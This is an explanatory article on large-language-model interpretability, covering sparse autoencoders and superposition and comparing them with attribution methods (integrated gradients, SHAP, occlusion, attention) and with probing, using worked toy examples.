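# Extracting features from large language models: how it works and how it compares with probing and attribution

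## What researchers hope to learn from a model's internals

Feature extraction is a family of methods in AI interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. These methods break the internal activity of a large language model, which consists of long lists of numbers, into many components, called features, that people can try to name. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds the model's internal numbers from a few active features at a time. Attribution and probing are two older alternatives. Attribution scores how much each input or internal part contributed to an output. Probing trains a simple classifier to predict some property of the text from the model's internal numbers.

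Researchers need such methods because nobody writes a language model's behaviour by hand. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training adjusts billions of parameters to improve the outputs. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, an October 2023 announcement from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that researchers know the trained network's arithmetic exactly, since each neuron performs a simple operation, but do not know why those operations produce the behaviour they see. So they struggle to diagnose faults, repair them, and certify that a model is safe.

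In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for understanding a network's decision-making. People meet it if they can use knowledge of the network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, so a plausible story about the network is not enough.

### From text to vectors

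A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. To produce text, software picks one of those tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers (thousands in a large model), and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector at the word "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a new and usually longer list of numbers, applies a simple function that, in one common version, sets the negative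 ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the middle list is the activation of one neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a deliberately tiny transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, whereas large models have millions.

Each part of a layer adds its output to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, and after the last layer a final matrix converts it into scores for the next token. Halfway through the model, the residual stream therefore contains contributions from every earlier layer. This was one reason why Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted features from the middle of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. If several earlier layers each supply part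 of a concept, those parts have already been added together by that point.

The word "activation" covers all of these internal quantities, whether a single neuron's number or a whole vector.

### Concepts as directions

Most of this work depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Just as three numbers define an arrow with a length and a direction in ordinary space, the several thousand numbers in an activation define an arrow in a space with more dimensions. Under this hypothesis, the farther the activation extends along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

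The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a given direction. To compute it, we multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add the results. Suppose a toy model has activations of three numbers, and the direction for "French text" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one. If a sentence's activation is (2, 1, −1), the dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2, so the sentence scores 2 for French. Another sentence's activation, (4, −3, 5), is much longer, but its dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0, so that sentence scores 0 for French.

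Researchers can also use the French direction to change an activation, an edit they call steering. Adding three times the direction to the second activation gives (5.8, −0.6, 5), and its dot product with the direction is now 3. If later layers respond to that direction, the model's output should shift towards French.

A single neuron is a special case: reading off the first number is the same as taking the dot product with (1, 0, 0). The French direction in the example has no neuron of its own, and it shares the first two with whatever else uses them. In real models most neurons take part in several unrelated concepts, which many researchers explain by superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs in more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The natural next step is to look for the directions themselves. Bricken and colleagues write an activation vector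 $x$ as approximately

$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and each $f_i$ is a number for how active that feature is on this piece of text. For any one piece of text nearly all the $f_i$ should be zero.

As evidence that concepts are directions, Bricken and colleagues cite classic work on word vectors, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" lands near "queen", and a long record of interpretable directions in other networks. This is decent evidence that many concepts have directions, but much weaker evidence that all of them do. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has had little testing and that some concepts may occupy higher-dimensional shapes.

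### Three questions about one answer

Take the prompt "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A good model answers "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas.

Researchers may want to know which inputs mattered to a model's output. An attribution method gives every token in the prompt a score, and one would expect "Dallas" and "capital" to score high. Sharkey and colleagues trace this line of work to the question of why a model made a particular decision. The answer concerns a single output, and a method that scores inputs can only identify words in the prompt, so it cannot identify "Texas", which the prompt doesn't contain.

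A researcher may instead want to know whether a particular piece of information is present inside the model. Probing can test this, but only for information the researcher has thought to look for. To test for information about Texas, for example, the researcher collects prompts about places in Texas and places elsewhere, labels them, records the activations and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. If the classifier does well on new prompts, the activations carry information about Texas.

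A probe can also find a feature in a layer where the network has not yet computed it. Chris Olah gives an example from image recognition in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Image classifiers reliably contain a detector for dog heads, and the layers just before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Those parts together predict a dog head very accurately, so a probe on the earlier layer will seem to find a dog-head detector there, when the probe itself is combining the parts.

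Researchers still need to find out which internal variables the model computes with. For example, it may have a variable that stands for Texas, which "Dallas" activates and which the answer "Austin" depends on. To find such variables, feature extraction first breaks the activations into components and then tries to identify what each one represents. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this with probing, which starts with a given role and looks for the components that fill it.

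These are starting points, and in practice researchers combine the methods. They apply attribution to features as well as to words, and they check probes by editing the model along the direction a probe has found. But the questions remain distinct, and mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another causes a good deal of confusion about what interpretability has achieved.

### The promise

The best-known case for feature extraction comes from Anthropic's researchers, who made several promises at once.

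The most distinctive hope was to discover concepts without listing them in advance, since people may well draw up the wrong list. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks). People might do this with simple carries, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Templeton and colleagues point to Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. The first team to study it looked for "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here", and concluded that the model did not store the board as directions. A second team found that it did, once they coded each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Templeton and colleagues argue that a method with no list would have avoided the first team's assumption. That seems right, but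 the second team used probes and a better guess, so the example shows the danger of a wrong list more than it shows that feature extraction avoids it.

Researchers also hoped to get a reusable vocabulary of features. Probing can require a new labelled dataset for each concept. Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once and yields millions of features. Templeton and colleagues report that one or a few well-chosen prompts are typically enough to find the features relevant to a new question, though they left open whether this would be an advantage in practice.

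Researchers also hoped to monitor and edit features. Bricken and colleagues write that a good decomposition would let researchers work out how much a feature contributed to a particular output, monitor a network for a chosen feature, change behaviour predictably by changing a feature's value, and show that a network uses some property of the text when it produces an answer. This is possible only if people can describe when each feature is active, the feature's effects on later layers agree with that description, and the features together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. Much of the later dispute is about whether the dictionaries that SAEs actually learn, meaning their full sets of feature directions, meet these conditions.

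Bricken and colleagues saw all this as a first step toward understanding circuits, in which features act on one another. The Dallas question comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In his account, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature through a circuit for "located within", and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin".

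The most ambitious hope was to find a complete set of a model's features. For safety, Olah wrote, people want to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Ordinary testing cannot support such claims because it measures average performance on a sample of inputs, and the worst behavior may occur on inputs that nobody sampled. There are far too many possible inputs to check one by one, but there might be few enough features to check them all, which would be one way to examine everything the model can do. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative. It is still why the number of features matters so much, since a dictionary of features with large gaps cannot support a claim that something is absent, even if it is very useful for finding things.

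By late 2023 the remaining difficulty seemed to be scale. After splitting the 512 neurons of the tiny transformer into more than 4,000 features, Anthropic announced that the next primary obstacle was "engineering rather than science". Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes a passage in which Bricken and colleagues consider a single layer of 10,000 neurons and an autoencoder with a hundred features per neuron. Each of the resulting million features needs 10,000 numbers to detect it and 10,000 more to write it back, so the autoencoder for that one layer would have about 20 billion parameters.

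Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. They thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of the full set, and that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take more computing power than training the model had. Amodei estimated that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, compared with the roughly 30 million features found. Even 30 million is a generous count, since about 65% of the 34 million features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million that did.

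Amodei wanted a "brain scan" for models that would be likely to reveal flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. His essay described a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Some laboratories have since changed their priorities.

### Four ways to succeed

With so many promises in play, two researchers can both report that features "work" and mean different things. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies up to October 2026 and separated four outcomes:

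- **Recoverability** is whether the method finds the structure that is really there. Researchers can measure this directly only when they know the right answer, for instance on artificial data that they generated from a known dictionary.
- **Semantic interpretability** is whether a feature's description makes predictions, about when the feature is active or what it does, that set it apart from other features.
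- **Mechanistic faithfulness** is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
- **Behavioural utility** is success at a stated task, such as making a model refuse harmful requests, with the side effects counted.

Even if editing a feature changes the output as predicted, this does not prove that the model was using that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues show why with an example small enough to check by hand, which builds on earlier work by Makelov and colleagues.

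Suppose a model's activation consists of three numbers, which are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. The rest of the model does not use the first number and outputs the sum of the other two, so the output is 1 on A and 0 on B. The third number accounts for the entire difference in output. The second could affect the output but is zero on both inputs.

A researcher proposes a feature that points equally along the first two numbers, in the direction (1, 1, 0). It looks good because it is active on A and inactive on B, so it tells the inputs apart. To test it causally, the researcher takes the part of A's activation that lies along this direction, which is (1, 1, 0), and copies it into the run on B. The output on B changes from 0 to 1, matching the output on A.

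The third number, which carries the difference in the unedited model, did not change. The edit took a signal from a number that doesn't affect the output and wrote it into one that is normally idle, creating a new route to the output. Copying the numbers one at a time reveals the problem. Copying only the first or only the second changes nothing, but copying only the third turns B's output into A's. The proposed feature still predicts which input the model received, and somebody who only wanted to control the output could still use it.

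## Attribution: scoring which inputs mattered

For a language model, the output to be attributed is often a log-probability, such as the one the model gives to "Austin" after the Dallas question. In the attribution literature, "feature" usually means an input, such as a token or a pixel, rather than an extracted component.

The most direct method is occlusion, which *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes as masking or replacing a token, running the model again, and recording how much the log-probability of the response changes. Occlusion needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes a separate run for every token, and a long document has thousands.

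Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass through the network gives them for all inputs at once. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Words can't change by small amounts, so the methods work on embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the model, and combine the results for each vector into one score. Many methods also multiply the gradient by the input, because in a linear model the coefficient times the input is exactly what that input adds to the output.

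### When the gradient is zero

Suppose a model computes $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, and both inputs are 1. They could represent two sentences in a document that each give the answer. The sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change to either input doesn't change the output, and both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives both inputs a score of zero, because $f(0,1)$ and $f(1,0)$ are still 1. Yet removing both would lower the output to 0, so they should get some credit.

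Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The user picks a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or an embedding of zeros. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

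With (0, 0) as the baseline, the path in our example runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. Up to $\alpha = 1/2$ the sum is below the cap and each gradient is 1. After that each gradient is 0. The integral is therefore 1/2, and each input scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. This is always true of integrated gradients, a property called completeness:

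$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Shapley-value methods, the best known of which is SHAP, also achieve completeness. They switch the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, credit each input with the change it causes, and average over all possible orders. In our example, whichever input is switched first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each input again averages 0.5.

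The two methods can give different scores. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input along the whole path. Shapley scores are 1/2 each because the output stays at zero until both inputs are switched on. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They prefer integrated gradients for deep networks partly because they require less computation. 20 to 300 gradient calls are enough, whereas $n$ inputs can be switched on in $n!$ orders, and even one order takes $n$ runs.

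### Randomising the model

Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would tell a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model. The next year, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found experiments that could expose some bad methods. They reasoned that if a method explains what a network has learned, destroying what the network has learned should change the method's output.

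*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the saliency maps (attributions drawn as images) at each stage with the originals. In a second test, it trained networks on shuffled labels to over 95% accuracy, which they could reach only by memorising the data.

Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back, gave nearly the same maps even when the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. Plain gradients changed, as they should. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because the formula multiplies by the input, which is a picture of a bird. Someone judging by eye would have missed that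 the pattern of positive and negative scores had broken down. Its rank correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that this result depends on the task. Guided Backprop passed when images contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights. A method that fails the check is useless for debugging that model, but passing is weak evidence that its maps are correct, since nobody knows what the correct map looks like. Researchers have since run similar tests on sparse autoencoders.

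### The dispute over attention

An attention mechanism gives each position a set of weights, adding up to one, that determine how much it takes from every other position. These weights seemed to provide attribution without extra computation. Many papers displayed them as heatmaps over the text and treated the words with the highest weights as the reason for the output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice, mostly on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. They expected explanatory weights to agree with other measures of importance, but found only weak agreement. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement, and on one newsgroup task it was about 0.1. The IMDB figure rose to about 0.65 with a simpler network that processes each word separately, so the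 weak agreement is probably due to LSTMs mixing information between words. In an LSTM, as in a transformer, the vector at the word "waste" also contains information from other words, so a high weight on that vector is not quite a high weight on the word.

Jain and Wallace then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the trained ones but left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. In one negative review, the trained weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", and the prediction was the same.

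Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set them separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention weights. They found such models, but the attention weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had.

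Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence came from putting the attention weights into a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. In detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the LSTM's trained weights and 0.503 with the adversarial ones. The trained weights evidently carry information about which words matter. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

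Calibrating the attention weights helped with transformers, which have many attention heads in every layer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging attention over all heads is quite inaccurate for some models. They removed random parts of the input, 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, and fitted a coefficient for each head to the effects. Their method, AT2, performs about as well as approaches that need many removals for every new text, and it takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

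### Equal scores, different behaviour

Completeness does not guarantee that the scores are informative. The three functions below all go from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1), and both integrated gradients and Shapley values give each input 0.5 in all three cases.

| Function | Score of each input | Slope in $x_1$ at (1, 1) | Output if $x_1$ becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
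| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

So a user cannot tell from the scores what will happen if $x_1$ changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general version. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

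The proof relies on the baseline. These attribution scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input being explained, so we can give them any value by changing the model there while keeping it fixed near the input. Suppose a loan model depends only on credit score. As credit score increases from the baseline, the approval probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, then falls to 0.7 at the applicant's actual credit score. Completeness requires an attribution of +0.5, the difference between 0.7 and 0.2, even though a slightly higher credit score would reduce the applicant's chance of approval.

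Now suppose a user has to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input from the attribution alone. If the class of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity is the worst-case chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of rejecting it when the second is true. A coin toss does equally well.

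That is a worst case over all possible models, and the methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, none of them a language model. SHAP and integrated gradients stayed near chance in almost every experiment, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to that input. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

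One recommendation is to state the question exactly and then query the model as often as needed to answer it. This can take many runs. For example, checking whether ten pixels affect a fairly smooth model takes roughly 20,000 runs to get above 90% sensitivity with no false alarms.

### What attribution does well for language models

Recent work on language models mostly starts from an exact question: how much less likely would this response be if these tokens were missing? Attribution answers this well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to HotpotQA, where each question needs two passages hidden among distractors. They scored the passages with an attribution method called AT2, then asked the model again with only the highest-scoring passages, which improved its answers.

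*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the effect of removing many tokens at once among the individual tokens. The method runs the model on the real prompt and on a copy with the chosen tokens masked, and measures the drop in the log-probability of one fixed response. A single backward pass then distributes this drop. At each step, it uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs instead of the slope at one point, which ordinary gradients use. In our first example, the sum goes from 0 to 2 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1/2 and each input again gets 0.5. When two quantities inside the network change together and multiply, the method splits their joint effect equally, so the division among tokens is partly a convention, although the total is measured.

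DeltaTrace had the best result of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks in a test on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, that deletes tokens in order of their scores. On mathematics problems its deletion score was 0.23, against 0.35 for the next best method (lower is better). It also recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the sentences planted as evidence in long texts than FlashTrace, the closest competing method. A method can look better in such comparisons simply by keeping more of the text, so *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares methods with the same share of the input kept.

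Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three open-weight models on a cybersecurity corpus, then asked them questions alongside passages from that corpus and passages that were new to the models. Four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after fine-tuning, with agreement of only 0.34 to 0.56 out of 1. When the scores were used to tell which passages the model already knew, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

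Trinh and colleagues count it as a failure when a passage that supports the answer gets a low score. But under the removal definition, the low score is correct because the model could have answered without the passage. Treating the scores as citations is risky because a passage that fully supports the answer can look irrelevant.

### Missing steps

Given the Dallas question, one model might reach "Austin" by working out Texas first, while another might have memorised the answer. If the two models give the same output for every possible input, integrated gradients must give them the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues made this requirement an axiom, called implementation invariance, because they held that credit for an output should not depend on how a network computes it. That is sensible for assigning credit, but it means the scores cannot show whether the model worked out Texas first.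 DeltaTrace carries its scores back through every layer, but it also ends with one number per token.

Models that write out their reasoning show some of the steps between the input and the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also score how much each sentence of this reasoning influences the final answer. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, scores how much each token contributes to every later one, so that an answer can be traced back through the reasoning to the original evidence. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", these methods can identify that sentence as an influence on the answer. But if it answers "Austin" straight away, there is no such sentence, and researchers need to find a component inside the network that represents Texas. The obvious candidate was the individual neuron.

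## Why single neurons were given up as the unit of explanation

Neurons looked promising because an MLP layer applies the function that sets negative numbers to zero to each neuron separately, which can lead training to align concepts with individual neurons. Nothing similar favors individual numbers in the residual stream. If someone rotated all its vectors and undid the rotation in the weights that read them, the model would behave identically with different numbers inside it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the word "neuron" only where an activation function makes the individual numbers special. Even there, concepts may not match individual neurons.

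### The cat-and-car neuron

In vision models, single neurons often responded to one recognisable feature. For *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew on thousands of hours of studying neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They found neurons for curves at particular angles and for dog heads. The photographs that activated a curve neuron most strongly contained curves at the expected angle, and so did artificial images that an optimiser had built from noise to activate it. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually became inactive and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also worked out a curve-detecting procedure from the weights. When they set new weights by hand to follow it, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

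Other neurons did not correspond to a single concept. The best-known is unit 55 in layer mixed4e. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already shown that it responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share a subtle visual property, but images optimised to activate the unit contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic.

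Polysemantic neurons make it very hard to follow a computation through the weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can consider these separately.

Olah and colleagues also described a car-detecting neuron that responds to wheels below windows. In the next layer, the car signal was spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and interpreted it as a way to save neurons, which would work as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Cammarata has since withdrawn this interpretation of the car circuit in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), because no later neuron reads out the combination.

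### Scoring neurons in language models

Nobody can inspect every neuron in a language model by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 do it for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated each neuron most, along with the activations, and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the team scored each description by how well the predictions correlated with the real values.

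The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later study that reused the data. When OpenAI announced the project, it reported just over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about 0.3% of the total. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure, far below the share found with newer tools in current models.

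A low score can mean that the neuron is polysemantic or that GPT-4 described it badly. The average score rose with more capable explainer models, and people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, although theirs also scored low. OpenAI also pointed out that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. So the 1.7% is better read as the procedure's success rate than as the share of neurons with one meaning.

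High scores did not guarantee that an explanation was accurate either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all the text that fitted its description and on no other text. It also edited activations to test whether the neuron affected the output as the description implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no effect of the kind implied.

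Bricken and colleagues had one of their team score neurons and extracted features from a one-layer transformer without knowing which was which. The rater formed an interpretation of each and gave up to 3 points for confidence in it, 5 for how well it fitted the strongly activating tokens, 3 for whether it fitted the effects on the output, and 3 for how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

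The rater saw examples from the whole range of activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to only one thing when judged by their strongest activations alone. This made the test stricter than most earlier ones, but it covered only 162 neurons and features, and the rater was one of the researchers behind the method. The model was also tiny, so it had to fit a great deal into very few neurons.

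Results in larger models were more mixed. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes for more than 100 properties of text but limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one. In the middle layers, single neurons seemed dedicated to properties such as "this is Python code". In the early layers, the models represented phrases such as "social security" with combinations of neurons, each of which also responded to many unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim that any neuron has exactly one meaning, because they had no conclusive test for it.

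### A model of superposition small enough to inspect

Nobody knows the full list of concepts in a real model, so nobody can check whether the model stores more concepts than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training tiny networks on artificial data whose concepts they had chosen themselves.

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per concept. Each number is zero when its concept is absent and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the original:

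$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction the network gives to concept $i$. To recover concept $i$, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with that direction, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias), and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). Training minimises the squared error, with each concept weighted by its importance $I_i$. Elhage and colleagues mainly varied sparsity, the probability that a concept is absent.

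With five concepts and room for two numbers, the results were as follows:

| How often each concept is absent | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Never | The two most important concepts get perpendicular directions, and it ignores the other three |
| 80% of the time | Four concepts form two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions, and it ignores the fifth |
| 90% of the time | All five concepts get directions, arranged as a pentagon |

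An opposite pair is the simplest kind of superposition. It stores two concepts in one number, with one making the number positive and the other making it negative. A ReLU can recover either concept when it is active alone, but if both are fully active, they cancel and neither can be recovered.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Every overlap between two directions then causes an error, positive or negative, and this outweighs the benefit of storing another concept. With the ReLU, if a single concept is fully active, the errors it causes in the others add up to

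$$\sum_{j \neq i} I_j \, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

Any term with a negative dot product and no positive bias is zero, so interference between directions that point away from each other adds no error. A negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, and the pentagon works only with such a bias.

### Five directions in a plane

The five directions have length one and are spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and non-neighbours have cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Every bias is −0.31, just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours. The table shows the network's outputs when concept 1 is fully active alone, and when concepts 1 and 3 are both fully active.

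| Concept | Angle | Only 1 active: dot product | Only 1 active: output | 1 and 3 active: dot product | 1 and 3 active: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only concept 1 is present, the network identifies it correctly, and the other four outputs are zero. The output for concept 1 is 0.69 instead of 1 because the bias reduces it as well. Trained networks compensate by making the directions slightly longer.

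When concepts 1 and 3 occur together, both disappear and the network reads concept 2, which isn't there. A better readout could not fix this. The sum of directions 1 and 3 is an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along direction 2, so $h$ is the same as if concept 2 alone were present at strength 0.62. The information about which of the two happened is gone. (Neighbours are safe. If 1 and 2 are both fully active, each reads as 1.)

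The scheme therefore works only if such collisions are rare. Suppose the five concepts occur independently. If each is present 10% of the time, 33% of inputs contain exactly one concept and 8% contain two or more. If each is present once in a thousand inputs, then among inputs that contain any concept, only about one in 500 contains more than one. If each is present half the time, 81% of inputs contain at least two, and the network does better to store two concepts properly and leave out the rest.

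A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Concepts represented by nearly perpendicular directions interfere little with each other, though the small errors add up when many are active at once. This seems to suit language, since most concepts are absent from most tokens. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with a modest public presence, including several of themselves, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

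The two numbers in the pentagon network are not neurons, because rotating the pentagon would not change the outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on the compressed numbers as well, using ten concepts and five neurons. When concepts were present at least half the time, each neuron represented one concept. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important concepts each had a separate neuron and the next three shared the other two. When they were present 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic and together represented eight concepts.

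A third version had to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs with 40 neurons, and its neurons also became polysemantic as the inputs became rarer. So networks can calculate with concepts in superposition as well as store them. Many of these neurons had a large weight for one concept and smaller weights for others, which would make them appear to respond to a single concept at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. Researchers had seen the same pattern in real language models.

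### From mixed neurons to feature extraction

Researchers have observed that many neurons respond to unrelated things, though how many depends heavily on the model and the tools. They have also established that training can produce superposition in toy networks. It is a hypothesis that superposition is why neurons in large models are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues supported this hypothesis mainly by showing that it fits earlier observations. For example, polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, where concepts are more specific and so probably rarer. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure that the pentagons and other geometry would.

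Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues showed with a model that has a single on-off neuron. Its inputs are of four equally common kinds, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is active only for A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is active for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two kinds of input. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

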